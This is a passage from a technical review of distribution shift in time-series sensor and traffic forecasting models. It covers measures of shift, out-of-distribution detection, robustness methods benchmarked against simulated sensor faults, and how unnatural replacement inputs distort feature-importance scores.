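Some regimes are easier to forecast than others, which could hide the effect of a shift. Bishi and colleagues allowed for this by measuring skill, which is one minus the ratio of a model's error to the historical average's error. The correlation between shift size and loss of skill was +0.02 ($p=0.98$), so the negative relationship disappeared and there was no evidence of a positive one. The METR-LA sensors in a new location no longer counted as a failure, because the historical average got worse by more than the models did.

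Weekends in LargeST-SD still had the largest loss of skill of the nine settings. Chronos-2's average error there was 26.14 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 21.57 for the historical average, so its skill was negative. It therefore did not fail because weekends are hard to forecast.

Whether a model does better or worse under a shift also depends on which error measure the operator cares about. During off-peak hours in LargeST-SD, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third, but its relative error rose by 63% because there were fewer vehicles.

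Computing the Wasserstein distance on rescaled windows did not make it track error better. Across the 18 combinations of model and setting, its correlation with error was −0.56 on rescaled windows and −0.51 on raw readings. This suggests that normalisation is not the only reason distance fails to track error. Even on rescaled windows, the distance does not account for time order or for what follows the window.

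### Distances between whole datasets

A study across separate datasets found a clearer relationship. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, trained models on each of 30 datasets in turn and tested them on the others. They used two forecasters, Lag-Llama and PatchTST, and summarised each dataset by the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of its 48-step windows. Treating the windows as normally distributed gives the distance

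$$d^2(X,Y)=\lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_X+\Sigma_Y-2\sqrt{\Sigma_X\Sigma_Y}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The covariance matrix records how readings at different points in a window vary together, so this distance takes account of time order, unlike the one in the traffic study.

The correlation between distance and error was above 0.60 for models trained on a traffic dataset and on an electricity dataset, but these examples were chosen for illustration. For Lag-Llama trained on hourly Uber trips, the correlation was negative.

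In *DISC*, a follow-up with 46 datasets, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a lower average correlation. They fine-tuned the foundation models Time-MoE and Lag-Llama on one dataset and tested them on others, with and without further training on the target. On 14 test datasets, the correlation for the Wasserstein distance averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.52 across the four tasks. The best single distance differed from task to task. A learned combination of ten distances averaged 0.60, but fitting it requires errors already measured on other pairs of datasets.

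The traffic study and the cross-dataset studies can both be right. Bishi and colleagues suggest that the correlation arises partly because separate datasets differ strongly in level and scale. However, Chen and colleagues had already rescaled their data to between 0 and 1, which complicates that explanation.

Differences in forecasting difficulty may matter more. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that their correlations also reflect how hard each target dataset is to forecast. If hard datasets tend to be far from the others, distance will correlate with error even where the mismatch does no harm. In the traffic data, the most distant regime was the easy one, which pushes the correlation in the opposite direction. Bishi and colleagues found no correlation after adjusting for difficulty, and neither cross-dataset study made this adjustment.

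The reference data also differ. Chen and colleagues measured distance from each model's training data. Chronos-2 and TimesFM were not trained specifically on weekday traffic, and their full training collections are not public, so the distance from weekdays to weekends does not measure distance from their training distribution.

### Scores from inside the model

Out-of-distribution detectors score individual windows instead of comparing whole sets of readings. Many use the model's hidden features, the numbers it computes between input and output. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

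$$S(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector of hidden features for window $x$, $\mu_c$ is the average of these vectors for training class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance within the classes. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little.

The formula also works directly on the two thermometers' readings. Suppose the readings average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it. The pair (2, 2) scores 2, while (2, 0) scores about 200.

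Another approach is to compress the features (or the window itself) to fewer numbers and rebuild them. The score is the reconstruction error, $\lVert h(x)-\hat h(x)\rVert^2$, where $\hat h(x)$ is the rebuilt version. With principal component analysis, this is the $Q$ statistic applied to hidden features. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, notes that the Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to the covariance estimate and that autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild their inputs, can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well.

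In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) tested such scores on 158 datasets. They trained a classifier on each dataset and checked whether the score distinguished that dataset's windows from those of other datasets. AUROC is the probability that an unfamiliar window gets a higher score than a familiar one, so random guessing gives 50%.

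When the unfamiliar windows came from the same type of sensor, the classifier's softmax confidence reached only 54% on single-channel data and 55% on multichannel data, while the Mahalanobis distance on the hidden features reached 92% and 88%. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar windows, the distance still accepted 16% and 18% of the unfamiliar ones. At that threshold, a model that runs every 15 minutes on familiar data would also raise about five false alarms a day.

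Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025), in *TS-OOD*, ran a harder test on 13 multichannel datasets. They trained classifiers on half the classes in each dataset and used the other half as unfamiliar data, so both came from the same source. Most of the detectors they tried were unreliable. The strongest ones modelled the hidden features, in some cases using reconstruction error.

Detection also depended on the quality of the classifier. For the reconstruction method, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the detector's AUROC was 0.885 under standard training. A plant with a poor classifier, which most needs warnings, would therefore tend to have a poor detector too.

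The two studies disagree about what makes a realistic test. Gungor and colleagues argue that series from different sources, such as brain recordings and industrial data, are too easy to tell apart. Lunardi and colleagues reply that splitting one dataset assumes identical sensing conditions and so leaves out many shifts found in practice. Neither design measures slow sensor wear or tests whether a higher score means a larger error.

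In models with per-window normalisation, hidden-feature scores also cannot detect a constant sensor bias, because the features are the same with or without it.

Pure concept shift is a more general problem because no score computed from the inputs can detect it, whatever the model. The Saturday failure may be partly due to concept shift.

### Estimating the error without labels

An engineer can also try to estimate the error rate directly from the model's confidence. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of labelled reference windows. The engineer finds the confidence level that 10% of the reference windows fall below, then finds the share of new windows that fall below it. If 25% do, the estimated error rate is 25%.

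The estimate works only if confidence falls when errors become more common. As shown earlier, a network can instead become more confident far from its training data. In one group of multichannel audio datasets, Lunardi and colleagues found an AUROC of 15% for softmax confidence, so the classifiers were usually more confident on unfamiliar windows than on familiar ones. They tested whether confidence could detect unfamiliar windows, not whether it could estimate error, but the result is a reason to doubt such estimates.

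The evidence for confidence-based estimates comes mainly from data other than time series. Bishi and colleagues cite work on images in which these estimates predicted losses of accuracy better than distances did. They propose, but did not test, monitoring the spread between a forecasting model's predicted quantiles, which widens when the model is less certain.

Liu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Going Beyond Static*, predicted a model's errors from properties of the time series instead of from the model's confidence. They trained a model to predict death in intensive care from 24 hours of records, then fitted a decision tree to its errors. The tree used both static information, such as age, and temporal properties, such as the trend or short-term variability of each measurement. On new patients, the model's error rate was 22.4% overall, 52.0% in the group the tree marked as most error-prone,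 and 3.7% in the group it marked as least error-prone.

The tree needs labels only for fitting. The new patients were also a random sample from the same hospital database. The result shows that temporal properties can identify where a model performs poorly under familiar conditions, but not whether the same rules would hold after a large shift.

### Attributing a loss of performance

Once a model's error has risen, engineers need to know which change in the data was responsible. Liu, Seedat and colleagues developed a method for this, called Time-Series Shift Attribution. It describes each record by a list of properties, $\tilde X$, and computes a score for one property $S$ at a time:

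$$\text{Attr}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_Q(\tilde X_{-S})-R_P(\tilde X_{-S})\right]$$

$R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the model's average errors on the old and new data, with every property except $S$ held equal. Suppose turbine windows with the same average wind and trend had an error of 5 last year and 9 this year. If high-frequency energy is the only property not held equal, its score is 4.

Part of that 4 may be unrelated to high-frequency energy. The relationship between the inputs and the right answer may have changed, or the records may lack something important. The difference that remains when every property is held equal is an estimate of this part. The scores may not add up to the total loss, because each comes from a separate comparison.

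Few windows match exactly, so the method trains models to predict the error in each population and a classifier to estimate whether a record is old or new. The combined estimate is consistent if either the error models or the classifier is correct.

Liu, Seedat and colleagues first checked the method on a shift they had created. They trained a model on patients with an average age of 57 and tested it on patients with an average age of 77. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 73.8%, and the method gave age the highest score. Reweighting the training data to balance the ages then improved accuracy on the older patients.

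In another case, the cause of the failure was not known in advance. A model that predicted the need for a ventilator dropped from 93.7% to 81.3% accuracy when its inputs came from new patients on their second day instead of the original patients on their first. The ten highest scores all went to temporal properties. To check whether the change of day was responsible, Liu, Seedat and colleagues tested the model on the new patients' first day, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The change of day therefore accounted for nearly all of the loss.

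These cases all involve classifiers and data from one medical database, so the method's value for industrial sensors is untested. The method also needs correct answers for some of the new data, so it can help explain a failure only after the fact. It also requires old and new records to resemble each other, because it discards any record that the classifier is almost certain belongs to one population. If a stuck sensor produces readings unlike anything in the old data, the method could discard most of that sensor's records, leaving little data for measuring the fault's effect.

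## Which methods make a sensor model more robust to shift?

Engineers can prepare a model for shift during training, build protection into its design, or adjust it while it is in use. How well a method works depends on what changes. Adding noise to the training data helps with noisy sensors but does little for missing readings. Per-window normalisation removes harmless changes in level, but it made forecasts worse when a sensor got stuck.

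### Training on altered inputs

Fault augmentation deliberately corrupts the training data. Software picks a fault and a severity, applies them to the input window, and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Training then adjusts the model until it forecasts well from corrupted windows too.

Random masking removes whole channels, chosen at random for each window. A model that relies on one of two thermometers makes large errors whenever that one is masked, so training pushes it to use both. If masking writes a zero, the pair (2, 0) could mean that the second thermometer is missing or that it reads zero degrees. An extra input that marks missing readings removes the ambiguity, but a sensor that gets stuck during deployment provides no such marker.

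Randomised training adds fresh random noise to each window. The two thermometers on one pipe show why this can help. Any model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ whose weights add up to 1 fits the training pairs perfectly. If each reading also contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error becomes

$$\sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

This is $13\sigma^2$ for the formula $3x_1-2x_2$, $\sigma^2$ for the first thermometer alone, and $0.5\sigma^2$ for the average of the two. Training on noisy data therefore favours the average.

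The noise also makes the model less accurate on clean readings. Suppose the pipe's temperature varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With equal weights that add up to $s$, the mean squared error on noisy readings is $4(1-s)^2+s^2/2$, which is smallest at $s=8/9$. When both thermometers correctly read 2 degrees above the mean, this model predicts only 1.78 degrees above it. Compared with weights that add up to 1, its squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.44 on noisy readings but rises from zero to 0.05 on clean ones.

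Adversarial training replaces the random noise with the most harmful small change:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),Y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ for the change added to the window, and $\epsilon$ for the largest change allowed to any single reading. Projected gradient descent approximately solves the inner problem. In each round, it moves every reading a small step in the direction that would increase the error, then cuts any change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$. After several rounds, training updates the weights to reduce the error on the altered window.

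For the thermometers, the worst change shifts the output by $\epsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$, which is $5\epsilon$ for $3x_1-2x_2$ and $\epsilon$ for either the average or a single thermometer. Adversarial training therefore rules out $3x_1-2x_2$ but, unlike training with random noise, gives no reason to prefer the average over a single thermometer.

### Training for new domains

Domain generalisation starts from data that come from several known domains, such as different turbines, and aims for a model that works on a new one. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do well overall while failing on some turbines. One way to discourage this is to add a penalty for uneven errors:

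$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_K)$$

where $R_k$ is the average error in domain $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Errors of 2 and 8 on two turbines have the same average as errors of 5 and 5, but their variance is 9 instead of zero. The penalty makes training favour relationships that hold on both turbines.

In 2022, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues released WOODS, an early benchmark for domain-generalisation methods on time series, with eight datasets that include videos, brain recordings and sensor signals. They adapted existing methods to these data and found that both the adapted methods and ordinary training left large room for improvement.

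Foundation models have since offered a different starting point, because they are already trained on many kinds of series. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRFT*, fine-tune them by reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to the recorded future. In TimeRFT, the model generates eight forecasts for each training window, and each stretch of a forecast earns a reward. Most of the reward is for accuracy:

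$$r=\exp(-\text{normalised squared error})$$

A perfectly forecast stretch gets a reward of 1, and a stretch with a normalised squared error of 1 gets 0.37. Forecasts also get smaller rewards for matching the short-term variation and frequency content of the recorded values. Training makes high-reward forecasts more likely and low-reward ones less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its pretrained version. The method also skips windows that are very easy or very hard for the pretrained model.

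Li and colleagues tested TimeRFT on the latest part of eight real datasets, so any shifts were natural, though their size is unknown. On average, its squared error was 10.2% lower and its absolute error 7.0% lower than with two standard forms of fine-tuning. On seven of the eight datasets, TimeRFT with a fifth of the training data had a lower squared error than ordinary fine-tuning with all of it. The main exception to its overall advantage was an air-quality dataset, where ordinary fine-tuning did better when only 5% of the training data was used.

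A second test is closer to domain generalisation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one set of Seattle traffic sensors and tested them on another. The squared error was 9.18 for the pretrained model, 5.07 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.64 after TimeRFT. They repeated the test with two electricity transformers and with electricity demand in two regions. In all three cases, ordinary fine-tuning on related data achieved roughly nine-tenths of the total improvement, so the choice of training method mattered, but much less than having related data.

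### Protection in the model and at prediction time

Per-window normalisation is part of the model's design. Another option is an ensemble, which averages the forecasts of several models so that their differing errors partly cancel.

Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of each input window, computes a forecast from each copy, discards the most extreme forecasts and averages the rest. It doesn't change the trained model. It can help if the model's output changes abruptly near the input. It doesn't help a linear model, because the noise averages out and leaves the original forecast.

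### Which methods helped against sensor faults?

Windmann and colleagues compared seven methods in their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench. They trained five kinds of forecasting model with and without each method, then measured the errors under eight simulated faults. Four faults change the recorded values: a constant offset, a weakened signal, random noise and a spike. Two distort the timing, one freezes sensors, and one creates a gap in all channels at once, which software fills by repeating the last reading.

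Each model's main score is its degradation under its worst fault, averaged over severities from mild to strong. With no robustness method added, the five models averaged 38% on Beijing air quality, 19% on the wind turbine, 20% on an electricity transformer and 34% on freeway traffic. Faults in the values did the most harm on the air quality and wind turbine datasets, and stuck or missing readings did the most harm on the transformer and traffic datasets.

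A fair test of fault augmentation needs different faults in training and testing. Testing a model on the exact faults it was trained on shows only that it can learn to handle those faults, and operators rarely know which fault will come next. Windmann and colleagues therefore trained on seven fault types that were not in the test, including gradual drift, amplified signals, clipped extremes and lost data packets.

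There is still some overlap between the two groups of faults. For example, lost packets and stuck sensors both repeat an old reading. However, none of the training faults resembles random noise, which was the worst test fault for three of the five models on both the air-quality and turbine data. Randomised training had an advantage on this fault because it adds random noise during training.

The table gives the average change from each method. The first number in each cell is the change in worst-fault degradation, in percentage points. The second is the change in mean squared error on clean data, with each channel scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Negative numbers are improvements.

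| Method | Air quality | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −13.6 / +0.004 | −5.9 / −0.005 | 0.0 / −0.005 | +2.3 / −0.020 |
| Randomised training | −14.6 / +0.026 | −3.6 / −0.003 | −0.4 / +0.009 | +1.1 / −0.007 |
| Fault augmentation | −3.9 / +0.005 | −1.9 / −0.001 | −0.1 / +0.003 | −2.5 / −0.013 |
| Ensemble | +0.7 / −0.009 | −2.3 / −0.007 | −0.5 / −0.005 | −1.9 / −0.017 |
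| Per-window normalisation | +5.3 / +0.005 | +11.0 / −0.001 | +12.4 / −0.045 | +26.7 / −0.063 |

Adversarial and randomised training helped most where faults in the values were the main problem. On the air-quality data, adversarial training protected the model nearly as well as randomised training, but raised error on clean data by about 1% instead of about 8%. On the turbine data, neither method raised the average error on clean data.

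The most fragile models gained the most from adversarial training. On the air-quality data, degradation fell from 63% to 29% for DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, but by only half a percentage point for TSMixer, which started at 15%. Adversarial training is therefore unlikely to help much if a model already copes well with noise.

The evidence that any method helps with missing data is much weaker. Fault augmentation had the lowest average degradation on the traffic data, but nearly all of the improvement came from one model, PatchTST, whose degradation fell from 68% to 50%. For the other four models, degradation rose by an average of 1.2 points. On the transformer data, no method in the table reduced average degradation by more than half a point.

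On traffic, adversarial training reduced the error under the worst fault by 0.016. It reduced clean error by even more, so degradation, the relative rise in error under the fault, increased. An operator who cares about the size of the errors would still prefer the adversarially trained models.

Ensembles lowered clean error and worst-fault error on all four datasets but hardly changed degradation. Randomised smoothing changed degradation by at most 0.2 points on the air-quality, turbine and transformer data. A training loss that gives less weight to large errors raised degradation on the turbine data by 14 points.

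These averages come from only four or five models per dataset, and random variation in training can matter as much as the method. When Windmann and colleagues retrained the unprotected models with two other random seeds, worst-fault degradation varied by up to 12 points in 18 of 20 cases, but by 211 points for PatchTST on air quality. Adversarial training still reduced average degradation on the air-quality and turbine data with all three seeds. Fault augmentation did so consistently only on traffic.

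Knowing the faults in advance made a larger difference. Windmann and colleagues normally chose each method's settings by the lowest error on clean validation data. When they chose by error under the test faults instead, fault augmentation's improvement grew from 3.9 to 9.0 points on air quality and from 2.5 to 6.5 on traffic. A plant with records of its own sensor failures could use them to choose settings in the same way.

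### Why per-window normalisation can make faults worse

Per-window normalisation increased average degradation on every dataset, partly because it lowered clean error on the transformer and traffic data, which makes any given rise look larger. But absolute error under a stuck sensor also rose on all four datasets, so lower clean error can't be the whole explanation.

Windmann and colleagues suggest that a lasting fault distorts the mean and standard deviation used for rescaling, although the benchmark did not test this effect separately. For example, the readings 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3.4. If the sensor sticks at 12, the window becomes 10, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, with a mean of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 0.75. If the network inside the model returned a rescaled value of 2 in both cases, the forecast would fall from 21.8 to 13.2. A model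 that rescales with fixed statistics from the training data avoids this error, although it still receives the stuck readings.

The result also depends on how severe the faults are. When Windmann and colleagues gave more weight to mild faults, the normalised models had a lower worst-fault error than the unnormalised ones on the transformer data and about the same error on traffic. Normalisation may therefore suit a plant whose sensors drift slightly but rarely get stuck.

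### Correcting forecasts with recent errors

A forecaster in use gets regular feedback, because the true values arrive after each forecast. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TEFL*, use these recent errors, or residuals, to correct the next forecast. If the model forecasts $H$ steps ahead, the latest forecast that they can check in full is the one made $H$ steps ago. Its residuals form a vector $e$, and the corrected forecast is

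$$\hat y'=\hat y+\mathrm{ReLU}(eW_1)W_2$$

where $\hat y$ is the original forecast and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are small learned matrices. If the last forecasts of a pipe's temperature were all three degrees too low, the correction can raise the next one.

The forecaster first trains alone, with a penalty on residuals that look like pure noise, since these would contain nothing to learn from. The forecaster and the correction then train together on stretches of data in time order, so the correction uses only errors that would already be known in practice.

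Residuals can be useful even when nothing has shifted. Suppose the best possible forecaster uses only the latest reading, and that reading happens to be too high because of noise. The noise makes the current residual too high, and it also makes the next forecast too high, so the next residual tends to be too low. Huang and colleagues prove that, for small noise, the covariance between consecutive residuals is approximately

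$$-\mu'\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\mu'$ is the average rate at which the next true value changes with the current one. If $\mu'$ is not zero, past residuals help predict future ones.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with five forecasting models on ten real datasets. Average absolute error fell by 2.3% to 13.6%, depending on the dataset. They then added artificial shifts to three of the datasets. The error fell by 8% to 11% with 30 added shocks, each fading over 192 steps, and by 13% to 20% with an offset that grew steadily in the second half of the data.

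The most impressive results come from artificial shifts, which are the least informative about real ones. A steadily growing offset produces errors in the same direction for a long time, and this correction can exploit that. It would not help with a shift that ends before the first full set of residuals arrives.

Sensor faults can also distort a correction learned from residuals, the differences between forecasts and readings. If the thermometer that supplies the true values starts to read three degrees too high, an accurate forecast appears three degrees too low, and the correction would learn to reproduce the fault.

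### Repairing the weekend failure in San Diego

When no residuals are available or the model has no such correction, engineers can try to adapt the model to the incoming data. Bishi and colleagues tested this and several other fixes on the San Diego weekend data, where the foundation model Chronos-2 had done worse than a simple historical average. The errors below are in vehicles per 15 minutes.

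| Model and change | Average weekend error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, unchanged | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2, adapted to each window | 27.80 |
| Chronos-2, 48 hours of input instead of 128 | 26.80 |
| Chronos-2, 24 hours of input | 29.76 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on all weekdays | 24.67 |
| Graph WaveNet, small weekday sample | 29.27 |
| Graph WaveNet, equally small sample including weekends | 15.35 |
| Graph WaveNet, weekends only | 15.60 |
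| Graph WaveNet with per-window normalisation | 27.85 |
| Choice of model by timestamp | 21.57 |

The adaptation method adds a small set of adjustable weights to Chronos-2. It updates these weights once for each new window, using only that window's readings. Bishi and colleagues chose the starting values by training on weekday data to reduce the pinball loss, which scores quantile forecasts. In their version, a forecast of the 90th percentile has a loss of 18 if the true value is 10 above the forecast and 2 if it is 10 below.

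Adaptation lowered this loss by 13.1% on weekday validation data but raised it by 8.3% on weekends, when the average error also rose from 26.14 to 27.80. Before training the adapter, Bishi and colleagues had publicly predicted that it would reduce the weekend degradation by at least 10%, so they did not choose the test to make adaptation look bad.

The input for a Saturday forecast is mostly weekday readings, so updating on that input could have pushed the model further towards the weekday pattern. Residuals from Saturday morning would contain at least some information about the new pattern, but Huang and colleagues did not test their method on these data.

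Retraining worked only when the training data included weekends. Bishi and colleagues trained Graph WaveNet, a model that uses the links between road sensors, on samples of the same size to separate the effect of the data's content from that of its amount. The model's weekend error was 48% lower when it was trained on a random sample that included weekends (15.35) than when it was trained on weekdays alone (29.27). Only about two-sevenths of the random sample came from weekends, yet the model did as well as one trained entirely on weekends.

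Per-window normalisation narrowed Graph WaveNet's gap between weekday and weekend errors from 43% to 26%, but this was because weekday forecasts got worse. The weekend error was still 27.85, so normalisation did not make up for the missing data.

The most practical fix for the foundation models was to stop using them on weekends. Bishi and colleagues compared Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average on validation data, separately for weekdays and weekends. They then used the timestamp to switch between the best method for each, which was Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends. The weekend error was therefore that of the historical average, 21.57. Over the whole test period, switching reduced the error from 21.70 with Chronos-2 alone to 20.46, while a Graph WaveNet trained on the full data reached 18.50.

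### Coverage of regimes or a better method?

In San Diego, covering the missing regime in the training data helped far more than any change to the method. The comparison of equally large samples is strong evidence for this, since it used the same model and varied only the choice of days. The Seattle traffic results also support this, because most of the improvement on new sensors came from simply training on related sensors.

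A better method can make up for a small dataset more easily than for poor coverage. TimeRFT often did better with a fifth of the data than ordinary fine-tuning did with all of it. The San Diego adapter had to make up for a missing regime, and the weekday data may contain no information about how weekend traffic behaves.

The weekend result is still one failure in one dataset, with one adaptation method. Weekends are also unusually easy to prepare for, because they recur, which provides records to train on, and their dates are known in advance. A worn bearing or a new product on the line may come with neither past records nor warning. For sensor faults, it is rarely possible to collect examples of every combination, so methods such as adversarial training may be more useful there.

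## How can a reaction to an unnatural input look like feature importance?

Analysts infer a feature's importance from how the model's output changes when they replace it. The feature may be one reading, a segment or a whole channel. The rule for choosing the replacement values is called the removal operator.

Replacing a feature removes its information but also gives the model a new input to react to, so a change in output doesn't by itself show that the feature was important. Suppose an analyst replaces the vibration signal in a pump's alarm model with a flat line, and the output changes. The model may have relied on the information in the vibration signal, or it may have responded to the flat line as it would to a stopped pump.

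### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of information and "spoofing" for the effect of the inserted value. The inserted value can contradict the values left in place, such as a high power draw, and it can also lead the model to treat the input like a different but ordinary one. For example, a running pump with a blanked signal can resemble a stopped pump.

A feature's importance is supposed to measure the effect of deleting its information. To isolate that effect, Li and Janson consider every replacement that carries no information about the particular input, and find the constant that changes the model's output least on average. All these replacements delete the same information, so any extra change caused by a different replacement must come from spoofing, which is the model's reaction to the replacement value itself.

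Li and Janson tried this on internal components of GPT-2-small, a language model, using the task of naming the person who receives a gift. For the median component, substituting the best constant caused 11.1% as much disturbance as substituting zero, 33.0% as much as substituting the component's average value, and 17.7% as much as substituting a value from another input. By this measure, most of the usual importance score was spoofing. The percentages could be quite different for sensor readings. Li and Janson also acknowledge that even the best constant may cause some spoofing.

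### Models that agree on real data can get different scores

Consider again the two thermometers on one pipe, which always agree, and a model that reports the pipe's temperature:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=(1+c)\,x_1-c\,x_2$$

When both readings equal $x$, the terms with $c$ cancel and the output is $x$ for any value of $c$. The earlier formula $3x_1-2x_2$ is the case $c=2$.

The output at (2, 2) is 2 for every $c$. Setting the second reading to zero changes the output to $2+2c$, which is still 2 when $c=0$ but 12 when $c=5$. An analyst would conclude that the second thermometer is irrelevant to the model with $c=0$ and very important to the model with $c=5$, although both models give the same output on every real pair of readings.

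If the analyst instead fills the gap with 2, the value that the first thermometer implies, the output doesn't change for any $c$. Blanking the second reading deletes no information about the pipe's temperature, because the first still contains everything known about it, so the whole change of 10 is spoofing.

A better constant reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose $c=5$ and the pipe's temperature averages 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. Replacing the second reading with zero changes the output by a mean square of $25\times(20^2+2^2)=10{,}100$. Replacing it with a reading from a random other moment reduces that to 200. The best constant is the average, 20, which reduces it to 100 but still differs from the first thermometer's reading whenever the pipe is not at 20 degrees.

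In the earlier example, gradient descent reached $c=-0.5$ or $c=0.15$ depending only on the starting weights. Setting the second reading to zero at (2, 2) changes the first model's output by 1 and the second's by 0.3, so the second thermometer would look more than three times as important in the first model as in the second.

If the output changes when someone replaces a reading, the test accurately shows that the replacement caused the change. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept this for any single trained model. But they argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, whereas a score computed from unfamiliar inputs also reflects the random seed and the designer's choices.

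Hase and colleagues give the example of a language model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. An analyst who replaces each word with a "mask" marker gives the model the same input every time. If the marker never appeared in the training data, every importance score depends on the model's output for an input it was never trained on. Their experiments are on text, but the argument also applies to a blank segment in a sensor window.

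### Permutation, Shapley values and integrated gradients

Occlusion replaces one part of the input at a time with a fixed value, as the calculation above did with zero. Other attribution methods have the same weakness, though it is sometimes harder to see.

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values between examples and measures how much the model's average error rises. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that the expected rise in squared error per example is

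$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight. If the thermometer readings have a standard deviation of 2, the second thermometer's importance is zero for $c=0$ and $2\times25\times4=200$ for $c=5$.

Hooker and Mentch also tested more flexible models on simulated data with known weights. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had equal weights, but two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With 2,000 examples, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct.

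Linear models ranked the features correctly in both cases because two features with a correlation of 0.9 still differ often enough for the data to determine the model's weights. The data can't do this for thermometers that always agree, so a linear model could also rank them incorrectly.

A simpler simulation shows how an irrelevant feature can seem important. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$. Where there were training data, a random forest's predictions followed $x_1$ roughly as they should. But almost no training examples had a large $x_1$ and a small $x_2$. For such pairs, some trees predicted the average outcome from examples where both features were large, and others predicted the average from examples where both were small. Shuffling $x_2$ creates many of these pairs, so the predictions change and $x_2$ seems important.

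Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that shuffling feature values can create impossible inputs, such as retired children, and that Shapley-based scores can also be affected by how the model extrapolates to such inputs.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its players. To treat features as the players, the method reveals them to the model one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. It therefore needs an output when only some features are known. Common implementations use marginal, or interventional, filling, which replaces the unknown features with values from other examples, regardless of the known features' values.

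Suppose the pipe averages zero degrees and both thermometers now read 2. With marginal filling, the expected output is 0 when neither reading is known, $2+2c$ when only the first is known, $-2c$ when only the second is known, and 2 when both are known. Adding the second reading changes the output by $-2c$ in either order, so its Shapley value is $-2c$. The first reading's Shapley value is $2+2c$. With $c=5$, the first reading scores 12 and the second scores −10, which add up to the output of 2.

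Integrated gradients do not replace one feature at a time. The method moves the whole input in a straight line from a baseline, usually zero, to its actual value, and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, give the score for time series as

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x)=x_{t,d}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha$$

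where $t$ is the time step, $d$ the channel and $F$ the model's output.

For the thermometers, the line runs from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and the readings agree at every point on it. But the second thermometer's score is −10 when $c=5$, because the partial derivative measures how the output changes when the second reading changes and the first stays fixed, which never happens in real data. A score can therefore depend on how the model responds to unrealistic inputs even when every point on the path is realistic.

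With real sensor windows, the path can also leave the training distribution. Halfway to zero, a day of temperatures around 20 degrees becomes a day around 10 degrees with half the usual daily swing. Jang and colleagues argue that gradients at such points may be weak evidence of importance. Per-window normalisation gives the network the same rescaled input for every positive multiple of a window, so it removes this difficulty for a forecaster, but it doesn't solve the problem with the partial derivative.

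### Why blanked time series look unnatural

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes off-manifold inputs as a critical flaw of attribution methods that mask or alter parts of a signal. Part of the difficulty is finding a value that represents a lack of activity. *Explanation Space* (2024) points out that in movement data and heart recordings, inactivity appears as nearly constant values that are not necessarily zero.

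A zero can also be meaningful. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) notes that it may indicate an anomaly. According to *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020), setting time points to zero often biases the data in a way that can help a model classify it. Blanking an important segment could therefore leave the output unchanged if the zeros happen to favor the same class as the values they replaced.

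*timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways to fill a blanked segment. Filling with zeros can create large jumps at the segment's edges. Filling with an average makes the jumps smaller, and random noise avoids a smooth or flat stretch, but neither restores the signal's normal pattern. None of these fills removes all the information in the segment, and explanations of a model that was not trained on such segments may be distorted.

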